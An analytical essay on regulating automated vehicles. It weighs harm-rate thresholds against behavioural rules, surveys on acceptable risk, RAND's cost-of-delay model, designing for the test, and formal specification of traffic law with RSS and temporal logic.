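Koopman and Widen's argument is stronger when the maker has chosen the behaviour. A person who runs a red light has often just failed to notice it, whereas an engineer who programs a fleet to roll through stop signs has decided in advance to break the law at every suitable junction. Koopman and Widen say that makers who find a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it. Their argument is a good reason to set a separate threshold for violations that a company designs into its vehicles or knowingly leaves in them, but it is less persuasive for a rare perception error that the company is trying to eliminate.

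Licence points also scale poorly, as Koopman acknowledges, because they assume one driver in one car. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, roughly as far as 15,000 people would drive in that time at 13,000 miles a year each. With one person's allowance of points, the fleet would lose its licence very quickly even if it drove better than almost anybody. A regulator could scale the allowance to the distance driven, but the threshold would then be a rate of violations rather than a judgement on each act.

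A robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly can cause rear-end crashes for which the following driver is blamed, so Koopman and Widen do not think a vehicle is safe merely because its crashes are someone else's fault. They want two comparisons with human drivers, one for crashes where the vehicle was at fault and one for all crashes. Koopman would also ask whether the vehicle could reasonably have avoided each crash, which makes blame largely irrelevant.

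### Dangerous acts that have hurt nobody

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, though nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person. Robotaxis had also driven into wet concrete and dragged fallen power lines down a street. More recently, they have driven past stopped school buses. Koopman counts such acts as safety failures even when nobody gets hurt.

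One reason to count rule violations is that they predict harm. Suppose that a vehicle injures somebody once in every 500 times it runs a red light. A fleet that runs 200 red lights in a year has a 67% chance of injuring nobody that way, but the 200 violations would be easy to detect. Even someone who cared only about total harm should therefore count violations, because they provide better evidence of the risk. On this argument, violations matter in proportion to the harm they predict, so a harmless breach of a technical rule would count for very little.

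The other reason is that exposing people to serious danger without justification is wrong even if nobody is hurt. The law treats a drunk driver who gets home safely this way, and on this view no later injury figures could excuse the act. Koopman's essay draws on both reasons, but they lead to different standards. If violations matter only as predictors of harm, a regulator should relax a rule once enough data show that breaking it is safe, but those data would not settle the matter if the act itself is wrong.

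### Ten thousand children

Koopman's central thought experiment, which combines most of these concerns, imagines that every car in the US becomes autonomous overnight and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But each of the 10,000 victims is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding vehicle that has just run a red light. Koopman expects the headline about dead schoolchildren to overwhelm the one about 30,000 saved lives.

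This is convincing as a prediction about public acceptance, and something milder has already happened. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged the pedestrian while pulling over. Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International that Cruise had to shut down its operations even though it claimed its data showed a dramatic advantage over human drivers. The case is not a clean test of public opinion, because Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the crash.

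The public would not necessarily be right to reject the vehicles. If the only alternative were today's roads, rejecting them would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, some of them children's. Koopman accepts that saving lives overall is good, and does not say that a regulator should reject the vehicles. Koopman suggests starting with vehicles that meet the other thresholds, even if they save somewhat fewer people.

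The example is persuasive partly because it combines several wrongs, and it is less clear when we separate them. Suppose the vehicles still killed 10,000 people by running red lights, but the victims were a cross-section of today's victims. No group would be worse off, and the complaint would be that the maker had not fixed an obvious fault. Now suppose all the victims were children who ran out from behind parked cars, too late for any driver to stop. The maker would not have been negligent and would have no fault to repair, but risk would have shifted to children. Many people who are sure about the original example would probably hesitate over this one.

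Defenders of a single harm rate can reply that people do not know in advance whether they will be victims, so everyone should prefer the world with fewer deaths. The German commission made a similar argument about programming cars to minimise casualties, comparing it with vaccination. Vaccination harms a few people, but it was in their interest too before anyone knew who they would be. However, the commission added the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally. Koopman's example fails that condition because children on foot would be in more danger than before.

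The reply is stronger if we consider whole lives, because everyone is a child at some point. At today's rate, roughly one American in 100 will die on the road over an 80-year life. In Koopman's world, with 3.6 million births and 10,000 child deaths a year, about one in 360 would. The victims would lose more years of life, but a parent choosing for an unborn child would still have good reason to prefer that world.

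This defence does not cover groups that people stay in for life. Someone who will always use a wheelchair, or who will never be able to afford a robotaxi, cannot expect later benefits to make up for the added risk they face as a pedestrian. Shifting risk onto such a group is therefore harder to justify than in the example with the children, though it sounds less shocking.

### Could one weighted number do the same job?

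A regulator could keep a single metric and give some deaths extra weight. Suppose that 400 of today's 40,000 victims are children on foot. If the regulator counts a child pedestrian's death as more than about 4.1 other deaths, Koopman's world scores worse than the present one. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of vehicles that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Those vehicles would score worse only if a pedestrian's death counted as more than ten occupants' deaths.

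Koopman's first answer is that nobody knows how to weight different harms. It is unclear whether a pedestrian's death is twice as bad as a passenger's or three times as bad, or whether the answer changes if the pedestrian is a child. A complete metric would also have to assign weights to running red lights and blocking fire engines, and a company could then offset ignoring traffic signals by saving one passenger. The deeper objection is that any set of weights allows greater safety for one group to offset reduced safety for another.

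That objection only partly succeeds, because thresholds also involve judgements about value. Under a limit of 20 pedestrian deaths, no number of other lives saved could make up for the 21st death, yet reducing the number from 20 to ten would earn no credit. It would be strange to value pedestrians' lives this way. Koopman softens the limit by forbidding only a "substantive" increase, but somebody still has to decide how large an increase counts as substantive.

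Even someone who thinks that lives can in principle be weighed against each other has practical reasons to prefer thresholds for regulating companies. An inspector can check each threshold without first agreeing how many blocked fire engines equal a death, and pedestrians can see whether the vehicles meet the limit that protects them. A company also cannot hide a bad result inside a good average. Thresholds are also compatible with weighted scores. In the interview, Koopman said that once a vehicle has met every constraint, its maker can optimise whatever it likes. A regulator could use a weighted score to compare vehicles that have already passed.

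### What people say they would accept

Surveys have mostly asked how low the total risk must be. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people about scenarios with different death rates. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), the respondents lived in Tianjin, China, and rated how acceptable the risk was of riding with a human driver or in a self-driving car. Based on curves fitted to the answers, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally acceptable.

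Insurance Journal (2018) reported a second, much stricter standard. Half the respondents would accept self-driving vehicles only at 1/350 of the world's current rate of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people. The researchers proposed treating a fourfold to fivefold improvement as tolerable and a hundredfold improvement as broadly acceptable, which would make the vehicles about as safe as trains and airliners.

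The stricter figure is a poor guide to what people will put up with. If the factor of four to five holds at that level of acceptance, half the respondents would also reject human driving unless it were some 70 to 90 times safer than it is now. Yet people use the roads every day, so respondents may be objecting to any stated number of deaths.

The fourfold to fivefold result has more support. Liu, Wang and Vincent found the same range in four studies in China and South Korea, although Peng Liu worked on both projects. In *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, an interview about the first survey, the researchers described its results as not conclusive. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes it between five and six times as safe as human drivers by that measure. If deaths had fallen by as much, its risk would be tolerable under the fourfold to fivefold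 standard.

People who want a fivefold improvement are asking for a stricter limit on total harm, which is a different demand from Koopman's. The Tianjin scenarios varied the number of deaths, but not who died or whether the car had run a red light. A survey to test Koopman's prediction would have to ask people to choose between fleets that differ in both of those respects, and tell them how many extra deaths the fairer or more law-abiding fleet would involve.

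## What can go wrong when behaviour is prescribed?

The main argument for regulating harm rather than behaviour is that regulators often prescribe behaviour badly. A rule can keep a safer machine off the road, or require the more dangerous action in a situation the regulators did not foresee. It can also go out of date, and companies can design their machines to do little more than pass its test.

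Scholars of regulation usually distinguish performance standards, which set a result and let each company choose how to reach it, from design standards, which prescribe the means. Performance standards have the better reputation because they let companies find cheaper or safer methods that officials haven't thought of. The Mercatus Center, a US research centre, notes that few rules are purely one kind or the other. For example, the duty to stop for a school bus is a performance standard for engineers, who can choose any sensor that works, but for a parent who cares only whether children get hurt, it prescribes one means of protecting them. A company that asks for "performance-based" rules may therefore want a limit on harm, or just the freedom to choose its own equipment.

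### The cost of waiting

The best-known estimate of what strict standards cost in lives comes from RAND. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple model of road deaths with and without automated vehicles. Its users choose how fast total driving grows, how safe ordinary cars become, when automated ones arrive and how quickly they spread. They also choose how safe the automated cars are at first and how quickly they improve. In simplified form, the deaths in any year are

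M × [a × r_A + (1 − a) × r_H]

where M is the total distance driven, a is the automated share of it, and r_A and r_H are the death rates of automated and human-driven vehicles. Waiting keeps a at zero for longer. It also keeps r_A high, because Kalra and Groves assume that the software learns largely from driving on real roads.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

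| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Years until 80% of miles are automated | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The late release saves 520,000 fewer lives, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them. In the main report, *The Enemy of Good*, they compared release at 10% better than human drivers with release at 75% or 90% better. The long-term totals were similar only if automated vehicles improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

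Something close to that has since happened. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have, yet a recall letter from NHTSA (2026) covered only 3,871 of its driving systems. Its cars drive about one in every 16,500 miles Americans travel by road. Waymo needed public roads to get this far, and its record covers only the cities and conditions it has chosen. But a developer can evidently pass a 75% threshold, at least for injuries, with a few thousand vehicles. The model's early release date has also slipped. Owens (2025) wrote in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* that nobody could yet buy a self-driving car that needs no human backup.

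A bigger problem for this argument is that Kalra and Groves compared different limits on harm and did not model behavioural rules, which lead to extra deaths only while they keep vehicles off the road. Suppose a regulator suspended Waymo's whole fleet for a month over a fault, and its passengers took human-driven cars instead. The fleet would drive about 17 million fewer miles. At the 2013 US death rate, and if Waymo prevents 80% of deaths, the suspension would lead to about 0.15 additional deaths. There would also be about 50 more crashes with injuries. These harms matter, but a regulator could reasonably accept them to get a serious fault repaired.

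Delay loses more lives when it holds back a larger fleet. Crashes on US roads killed 36,640 people in 2025, so vehicles that prevent 80% of deaths would save about 2,900 lives a year if they took over a tenth of all driving. Economists who warn about delay have this larger fleet in mind. Alex Tabarrok says in *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that thousands of lives a year are at stake. De Rugy makes the same argument in her column *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?* (2026), but concedes that the counts of serious crashes are still small. Both economists mainly blame lobbying by lawyers or unions, though, and neither shows that rules about driving behaviour have held vehicles back.

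In *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) told a US Senate committee that people are dying because the country is careless about road safety generally. Driving in the US is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and those countries did not achieve their lower death rates with automated fleets. This is good reason to doubt that robotaxis are the only remedy. But it does not show that delaying them is harmless, since a country can both lower its speed limits and deploy robotaxis.

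Strict rules might even speed up deployment if they prevent a backlash. Kalra told RAND that public anger over one crash could halt the industry, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The history of aviation offers some support for strict rules. Aircraft makers asked for federal safety rules because frightened people would not buy tickets, and Congress passed them in 1926. According to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the accident rate in the 1930s was about a tenth of the previous decade's. Aircraft were also improving quickly, so the rules were not the only cause of the drop.

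A regulator can also stage the release. In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, a US group founded by bereaved relatives and crash survivors, proposed requiring automated vehicles to be ten times as safe as human drivers before full commercial deployment. Under the proposal, developers could run supervised pilots at lower levels, such as twice or four times as safe. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a review by a contributor to the proposal, concludes that Waymo has already reached the tenfold level. Waymo has done so for serious injuries but not for all injury crashes, so a strict tenfold rule would hold back the fleet with the best published record, which is the mistake Kalra and Groves warned about.

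### When the rule requires the riskier action

Suppose a vehicle is waiting at a red light when a lorry comes up behind it too fast to stop. The junction ahead is empty. Rolling forward would avoid the crash but break the law, so a vehicle that always obeyed red lights would stay and be hit.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry in the US, found a similar problem in a proposed UN global regulation. The draft required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision until a road safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance objected that help can be slow to arrive in parts of the US, and the car might meanwhile be standing in a motorway lane at night. A general duty to pull over would be no better, because a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a crash. The safer action depends on whether traffic is approaching from behind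 and whether someone is under the vehicle.

Extra caution can cause crashes. Suppose a vehicle detects an object in the road that is almost certainly a plastic bag. If the vehicle brakes hard, there is a 2% chance that the car behind will hit it, and such a crash does a twentieth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian. Braking hard is worthwhile only if the chance that the object is a person exceeds 0.02 × 1/20, or 0.1%. If the chance is really 0.01%, a rule to brake hard for every uncertain object would spare one pedestrian in 10,000 stops and cause 200 rear-end crashes, which together would do as much harm as hitting ten pedestrians. Waymo's comparatively small advantage in rear-end collisions suggests a mild form of this problem.

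Regulators can deal with such cases by writing exceptions. The red-light rule could allow a vehicle to move forward when it must do so to avoid a collision and the way is clear. But the software may misjudge whether an exception applies, so a strict rule that is sometimes wrong can still produce fewer mistakes. For example, the strict rule does better if obeying the light is the wrong choice once in a million times but software with discretion wrongly runs one light in 100,000.

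Rules could also require reasonable behaviour instead of perfect results. The draft UN regulation said that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance called this unachievable because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and vehicles can't stop instantly. This criticism seems partly unfair, since a crash that no driver could avoid is arguably not caused by the vehicle's behaviour. But the Alliance is right that an absolute duty invites long arguments about causes.

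The Alliance also rejected the draft's comparison with a competent and careful human driver, because nobody has defined a measurable benchmark for one. Its preferred standard, the absence of unreasonable risk, is at least as hard to measure. More practically, the Alliance suggested developing performance metrics and pass criteria for particular scenarios. Owens, the chief legal and policy officer of the automated vehicle developer Nuro and a former acting head of NHTSA, also wants the agency to develop representative traffic scenarios and performance requirements. These would be behavioural requirements with measurable limits. Much of the industry, then, objects to behavioural rules only when they are absolute or vague.

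The Alliance's objection to putting traffic law in a federal standard is harder to answer. US federal vehicle standards must be objective, whereas state and city traffic laws often call for judgement. The Alliance accepts obedience to those laws as a design objective but says they cannot simply become part of a federal standard. It also considers regulating a separate software version for every jurisdiction impractical. This point is weaker, because one version can store many local rules, just as a navigation system stores local speed limits.

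### Standards written for a human driver

US vehicle standards are a clear example of rules that have aged. The 1966 law that created NHTSA requires the agency to set performance standards, which leave the choice of design to the manufacturer, but the agency wrote them assuming that a human would be driving. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of how 81 standards apply to new designs, especially those with automated driving systems. Some standards refer to a driver, and some test procedures depend on a person operating the controls. A manufacturer may therefore have trouble showing that a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals complies, even if the vehicle is safe.

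Owens gives an example of how slowly such assumptions disappear. After NHTSA revised its rules on protecting occupants in 2022, a delivery vehicle that carries nobody no longer needed a windscreen, but it was still unclear whether a different standard required windscreen wipers. The R Street Institute (2026), a free-market research group, argues that such requirements do nothing for safety in a vehicle with no human driver. It wants NHTSA to ask whether a new design is at least as safe as a conventional one.

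Makers of unusual vehicles can apply for an exemption if they can show their designs are safe. RAND described a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year for each exemption, while the industry was seeking up to 100,000. The low limit protects the public from an untested design, but a company can hardly build a business on so few vehicles. The lasting solution is to change the standards. *Trump Administration To Ease Safety Mandates For Automated Vehicles* (Ashraf, 2026) reports that NHTSA announced three rulemakings for this purpose in March 2026.

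This is mainly an argument against rules about equipment. Behavioural rules should go out of date more slowly. A requirement to stop for a school bus does not depend on whether the vehicle has a steering wheel, and it would still apply after almost any change to the vehicle. It would go out of date if the surroundings changed, for example if school buses began to send a radio signal instead of swinging out a stop arm.

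Lawmakers can plan for this by giving each rule a review date, after which it lapses unless the regulator renews it. Fodouop (2023) proposes a faster process in which NHTSA would use crash data and simulation tools to improve its standards after each crash. This would keep the rules close to the evidence, but a regulator that reacts to single crashes may write rules for freak events. US procedure is also slow. Owens notes that NHTSA published draft test procedures for driver-assistance features in 2019 but did not issue the resulting standard on automatic emergency braking until 2024. An automated vehicle may go through many software releases in five years.

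### Designing for the test

For nearly seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed the emissions test in the laboratory and then switched to a different mode on the road. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted level of pollution in ordinary driving. Makers of heavy truck engines had used the same method in the 1990s. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that their laboratory test averaged emissions measured at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. After some time on the open road, the engines' computers changed the fuel mix to improve performance. Coglianese and Nash say the extra pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

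A commentary from the Independent Institute defends the truck makers on the grounds that their engines met the regulator's standard on the regulator's own test. That may be a good legal defence, but it also shows how little the test revealed about the engines.

The developer of an automated vehicle could cheat in the same way, for example by programming it to recognise the location of a test track. If the scenarios are public, engineers can also tune the software until the vehicle passes them, without cheating. The vehicle may still drive badly when a child appears from an angle that the test does not include.

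This is a serious problem for behavioural rules, but the diesel cases show that outcome standards can have it too. The emissions limits were performance standards, which manufacturers could meet however they liked. They failed because the regulator measured performance in a small, predictable test. A harm rate measured on public roads is harder to cheat because there is no separate test for the vehicle to detect, but one estimated from a fixed set of simulated journeys would have the same weakness as the emissions test.

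Performance standards can also miss a harm when the regulator measures the wrong thing. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of early airbags. Manufacturers tested them with dummies the size of an average adult man, and the airbags that passed created extra danger for children and smaller adults.

The best way to counter designing for the test is to make the test unpredictable. eCFR's *Prohibition of defeat devices* lets the US regulator test heavy-duty engines in any conditions they could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. A vehicle regulator could similarly draw scenarios at random from a large pool. A vehicle that fails 5% of the scenarios in the pool has about an 8% chance of passing all 50 in a random sample. If it fails 1%, the chance is about 60%, so a random test of this size finds common weaknesses much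 more reliably than rare ones.

### Should a good record settle a lawsuit?

In 2017, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed using a fleet's overall record to help decide who pays for a crash. According to NYU Law, a manufacturer might avoid liability if fleet data show that its vehicles are at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Geistfeld treats the fleet as a single driver because all its vehicles share what they learn. He argues that a court should judge the design of that driver by the fleet's overall record, regardless of what happened in a particular crash.

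Manufacturers would have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, and Geistfeld suggests they do so by disclosing the insurance premium. They would stay liable for broken hardware, for malfunctions caused by programming errors and for designs that fail to treat bystanders and customers equally. The proposal would give companies a clear target, and juries would not have to decide how software should have weighed one hazard against another.

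A maker whose fleet has a good average could meet the standard without correcting a fault that is cheap to fix. Suppose human drivers would injure 1,000 people over some distance and a fleet injures 400. Fifty of those injuries happen because the maker programmed its vehicles to creep past loading school buses, which one engineer could change in a week. The creeping is deliberate, so it doesn't count as a programming error. The fleet could even injure another 100 people and still meet the standard, because it would be twice as safe as human drivers. Under ordinary product liability law in much of the US, courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which is a better question for a case like this.

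Geistfeld could reply that regulators would still force the repair, whatever the courts did about damages. Recalls do work this way, and Waymo's good overall record did not exempt it from two in 2026. In May it recalled 3,791 driving systems because, according to NHTSA (2026), they might slow down and then drive into standing water. In June it recalled 3,871 because the cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways. But a recall does not compensate anyone who was hurt before the repair. De Rugy endorses a different solution, modelled on a British law of 2018, in which an insurer pays the victim directly and then recovers the money from the manufacturer if the software was at fault. The victim gets paid quickly, and the manufacturer still has a reason to fix the fault.

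Geistfeld's proposal also relies on testing before the vehicles go on sale, which cannot supply enough data on deaths. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 550 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was at most half the 2013 US rate. The test is more realistic for injuries.

### Harm rates can be gamed too

A company can improve its harm rate by choosing where to drive. For example, a fleet might have 0.3 injury crashes per million miles on motorways, where human drivers have 0.6, and 4 in cities, where human drivers have 3. If it drives 90% of its miles on motorways, its overall rate is 0.67, compared with 0.84 for human drivers on the same mix of roads, so the company can truthfully report a 20% improvement. If the fleet drove half its miles in cities, its rate would be 19% higher than that of human drivers on the same mix. Keeping a vehicle away from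 roads it handles badly is sensible, so this is a problem only when a company uses the good average to win approval for more city driving.

The proposal from Families for Safe Streets would prevent this by requiring that vehicles never do worse than human drivers in any single operational design domain. Changing Lanes points out that too few deaths occur in small domains to enforce such a rule. It suggests judging each domain by injuries, insurance claims and unlawful behaviour that harms nobody, which would make the harm-rate standard partly a standard for behaviour.

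Companies can also push for a favourable human baseline. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) recounts that the company's defenders compared the robotaxi's response with a human driver's. An average driver might well have hit the child harder, but a careful driver who saw the double-parked cars and crossing guard might already have been going more slowly. A company will naturally prefer to be compared with the average driver.

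Reporting rules can distort the figures in either direction. US companies do not have to report their mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes, so a company with a poor record can withhold it. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that police and insurers hear about minor Waymo crashes more reliably than about minor crashes between human drivers, which makes Waymo look worse.

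Regulators can limit these problems by setting the baseline, the categories of road and the reporting threshold before they see the results. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) proposes a federal dashboard where anyone could compare the crash rates of automated and human-driven vehicles under various conditions, with a more detailed database for researchers and regulators. Waymo supports a national database that includes mileage.

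Waymo would gain more than any other US company from a standard based on harm rates alone, but it has not asked for one. Its chief safety officer, Peña (2026), told the Senate that no single metric fully captures safety performance and that Waymo uses 12 methods to decide whether its system is ready. Peña asked Congress to require a safety case from every manufacturer, with evidence that its system performs important driving skills safely. In *Rules of the Road*, the legal scholar Raviv (2026) would also add objective performance requirements and extensive simulation.

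## How can a required behaviour be written precisely?

A required behaviour is only useful to a regulator if two examiners watching the same drive would agree on whether the vehicle complied. They could easily disagree about "keep a safe distance". Engineers have four main ways to make such requirements precise. They can derive limits from the physics of braking, write traffic law in formal logic, rank rules that may conflict, or compare the vehicle with a mathematical model of a good driver. Someone still has to choose numbers or priorities under each method, and that choice often matters more than the method.

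### A safe distance from the physics of braking

The best-known physical limits come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They wanted to define mathematically the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They started from five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is poor.

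The rule about not hitting anyone from behind becomes a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_own) − v_f² / (2b_lead)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake
- a, the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
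- b_own, the least braking that the rear car will then apply
- b_lead, the hardest braking to expect from the front car

The formula covers the worst case that these assumptions allow. The front car brakes at b_lead until it stops. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at only b_own. The safe distance is the difference between the distances they travel.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s² and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The table gives the result for two values of the rear car's braking.

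| | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel before braking | 7.8 m | 7.8 m |
| Rear car's travel while braking | 32.0 m | 21.3 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 14.1 m | 14.1 m |
| Safe following distance | 25.7 m | 15.0 m |

The traffic is the same in both columns. The second car may follow nearly 11 m closer only because its maker assumed stronger braking. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it will hit the stationary car in front at about 33 km/h.

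Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher value for b_lead makes the model safer but the driving more timid. With no upper limit on b_lead, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as though it were standing still, which would increase the distance in this example to 40 m. They therefore want regulators to set the values.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a simpler method, a table of following distances. In the copy of the regulation on Lexploria, a legal research site, the table gives 20.8 m at 50 km/h and 26.7 m at 60 km/h, which works out at about 23 m at 54 km/h. An inspector can easily check a car against such a table, but the distances don't account for how well a particular car brakes.

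Whenever the distance falls below the minimum, RSS requires the rear car to respond in time and brake at b_own or harder until the distance is safe again. The advantage of RSS is a proof that the car will never hit the one in front if it starts at a safe distance and always follows this rule, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm this for driving along a lane, and extended the guarantee to code that can run in simulation. The proof covers only the car's decisions, so it doesn't help if the sensors fail to detect the car in front.

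### What IEEE 2846 standardises

The values in RSS are partly assumptions about what other people will do, and IEEE 2846 is a standard for such assumptions. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), the engineers' association that publishes it, the standard covers a set of common driving situations and lists the movements by other road users that a safety model must take into account in each. When the automated vehicle is following another vehicle, the model must account for how hard that vehicle might brake. At a junction with a blocked view, the factors include how fast a hidden road user might be moving.

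The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. But the list of assumptions contains symbols where a regulator would want numbers, and those numbers could vary widely. In IEEE's accompanying literature review, average speeds for people on foot were around 1.5 m/s, while the highest figure for a runner was 12.4 m/s, about as fast as any human has ever run.

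A company can take its values from recordings of real traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) does this for several situations. This is better than guessing, but the fastest pedestrian in one set of recordings may be much slower than the fastest one a fleet will meet. IEEE has since published a separate guide to choosing and validating the values.

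IEEE 2846 cannot be used to pass or fail a vehicle. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the standard has no procedure for assessing conformity, does not prescribe how the automated vehicle must behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles will be safe around each other. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) adds that regulators or manufacturers still have to work out how the standard's assumptions should change with the operational design domain. The standard also does not cover errors in perception and prediction.

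IEEE's overview describes 2846 as the only standard with a framework for acceptable risk, which seems too strong because the standard is a list without numbers. The list could still be useful if a regulator required every company to fill it in and publish the result. Anyone could then compare the companies' assumptions, such as whether children near a parked car might run.

### The school bus duty as a formula

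Some required behaviour, such as stopping for a school bus's stop arm, comes from traffic law and can't be derived from physics. To write traffic law precisely, researchers mostly use temporal logic, which adds terms about time to ordinary logic. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a version called signal temporal logic, which works on measured quantities such as speed and distance. Its main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until", and each can have a time limit.

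We need two basic statements to write the school bus duty. Let *arm* be true while the bus's stop arm is out, and let *short* be true while the car has not yet reached the bus. The duty is then

always [ (*arm* and *short*) → (*short* until not *arm*) ]

where the arrow means "if … then". In words, whenever the arm is out and the car is short of the bus, the car must stay short of the bus until the arm folds back.

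Such a formula is easy to get wrong. If we wrote instead that the car must "eventually" stop whenever the arm is out, a car could drive past the children and park around the corner without breaking the rule. If we defined *arm* as "there is a bus ahead with its arm out", a car could escape the duty to stop by overtaking, because the bus would no longer be ahead. The usual meaning of "until" also requires the arm to fold back at some point, so a recording that ended while the bus was still loading would count as a violation even if the car had stood still throughout. "Until" here must therefore mean "until the arm folds back, or for the rest of the recording".

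The formula also doesn't account for braking distance. If the arm swings out when a car travelling at 50 km/h is two metres away, the car can't avoid a violation. A fair rule would apply only if the car had room to stop. A regulator needs assumptions about response time and braking, like those in RSS, to calculate that distance.

Signal temporal logic can measure both whether a car complied and how well, using a value called robustness. Each basic statement gets a number, positive when the statement is true and negative when it is false. For *short*, the natural choice is the distance in metres from the car to the bus. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two values. A car that stops 4 m short of the bus and waits scores +4. A car that stops half a metre short scores +0.5, and one that drives 10 m past before the arm folds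 back scores −10.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of this work, describes the score as an advantage of temporal logic. An examiner could use it to find near-violations, such as a fleet that repeatedly stops with only half a metre to spare. But the score measures distance from a violation, not danger. Vehicle A, which crawls past loading buses, would score the same as a car that went equally far past them at 80 km/h. We could add a term for speed, but someone would then have to decide how many metres should count the same as one metre per second.

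### Words that resist translation

"Arm" is one of the easier words in traffic law to apply, since anyone with a clear view can see whether the arm is out, but a car can still get it wrong. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a January 2026 case in Austin, Texas. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, then sent a remote human assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. If *arm* stood for the software's conclusion about the arm, this drive would have satisfied the formula. A regulator has to define *arm* as the arm's actual position and check it with independent evidence, such as video from the bus.

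Other words require judgement. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translated parts of the UK Highway Code into Logical English, a restricted English that a computer can process. One rule requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and then wait for a "safe gap" in the traffic. The duty to stop is easy to translate, but a program cannot apply "safe gap" until somebody defines it.

German law requires drivers to leave enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a formula for this duty that is close to the one in RSS but leaves out any acceleration during the response time. With the figures from the first column of the table, it gives 21.6 m where RSS gives 25.7 m. Both are reasonable interpretations of the same sentence, yet a car following at 23 m would satisfy the *SanDRA* formula and violate the RSS one. The German sentence also includes the word "generally",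 which has no obvious place in a formula.

### Can language models write the formulas?

Experts would need a long time to translate a whole traffic code by hand, so researchers have tried using language models. An early system, TR2MTL, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to translate German and international traffic rules, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

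In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) tried to write 108 sections of Virginia's driving law as formulas, including the one on school buses. Several language models each draft a formula for a section. A program converts each draft into an automaton, a diagram of states that accepts some sequences of events and rejects others, and finds sequences that some drafts accept and others reject. Language models then check those sequences against the text of the law and revise the drafts. This repeats until the drafts agree.

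Real law was much harder than the usual test material. Virginia's legal sections average 273 words, while the instructions in a standard robot set average nine. Four models' first drafts had the same meaning for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the legal sections. After redrafting, the models agreed on 107 of the 108 legal sections.

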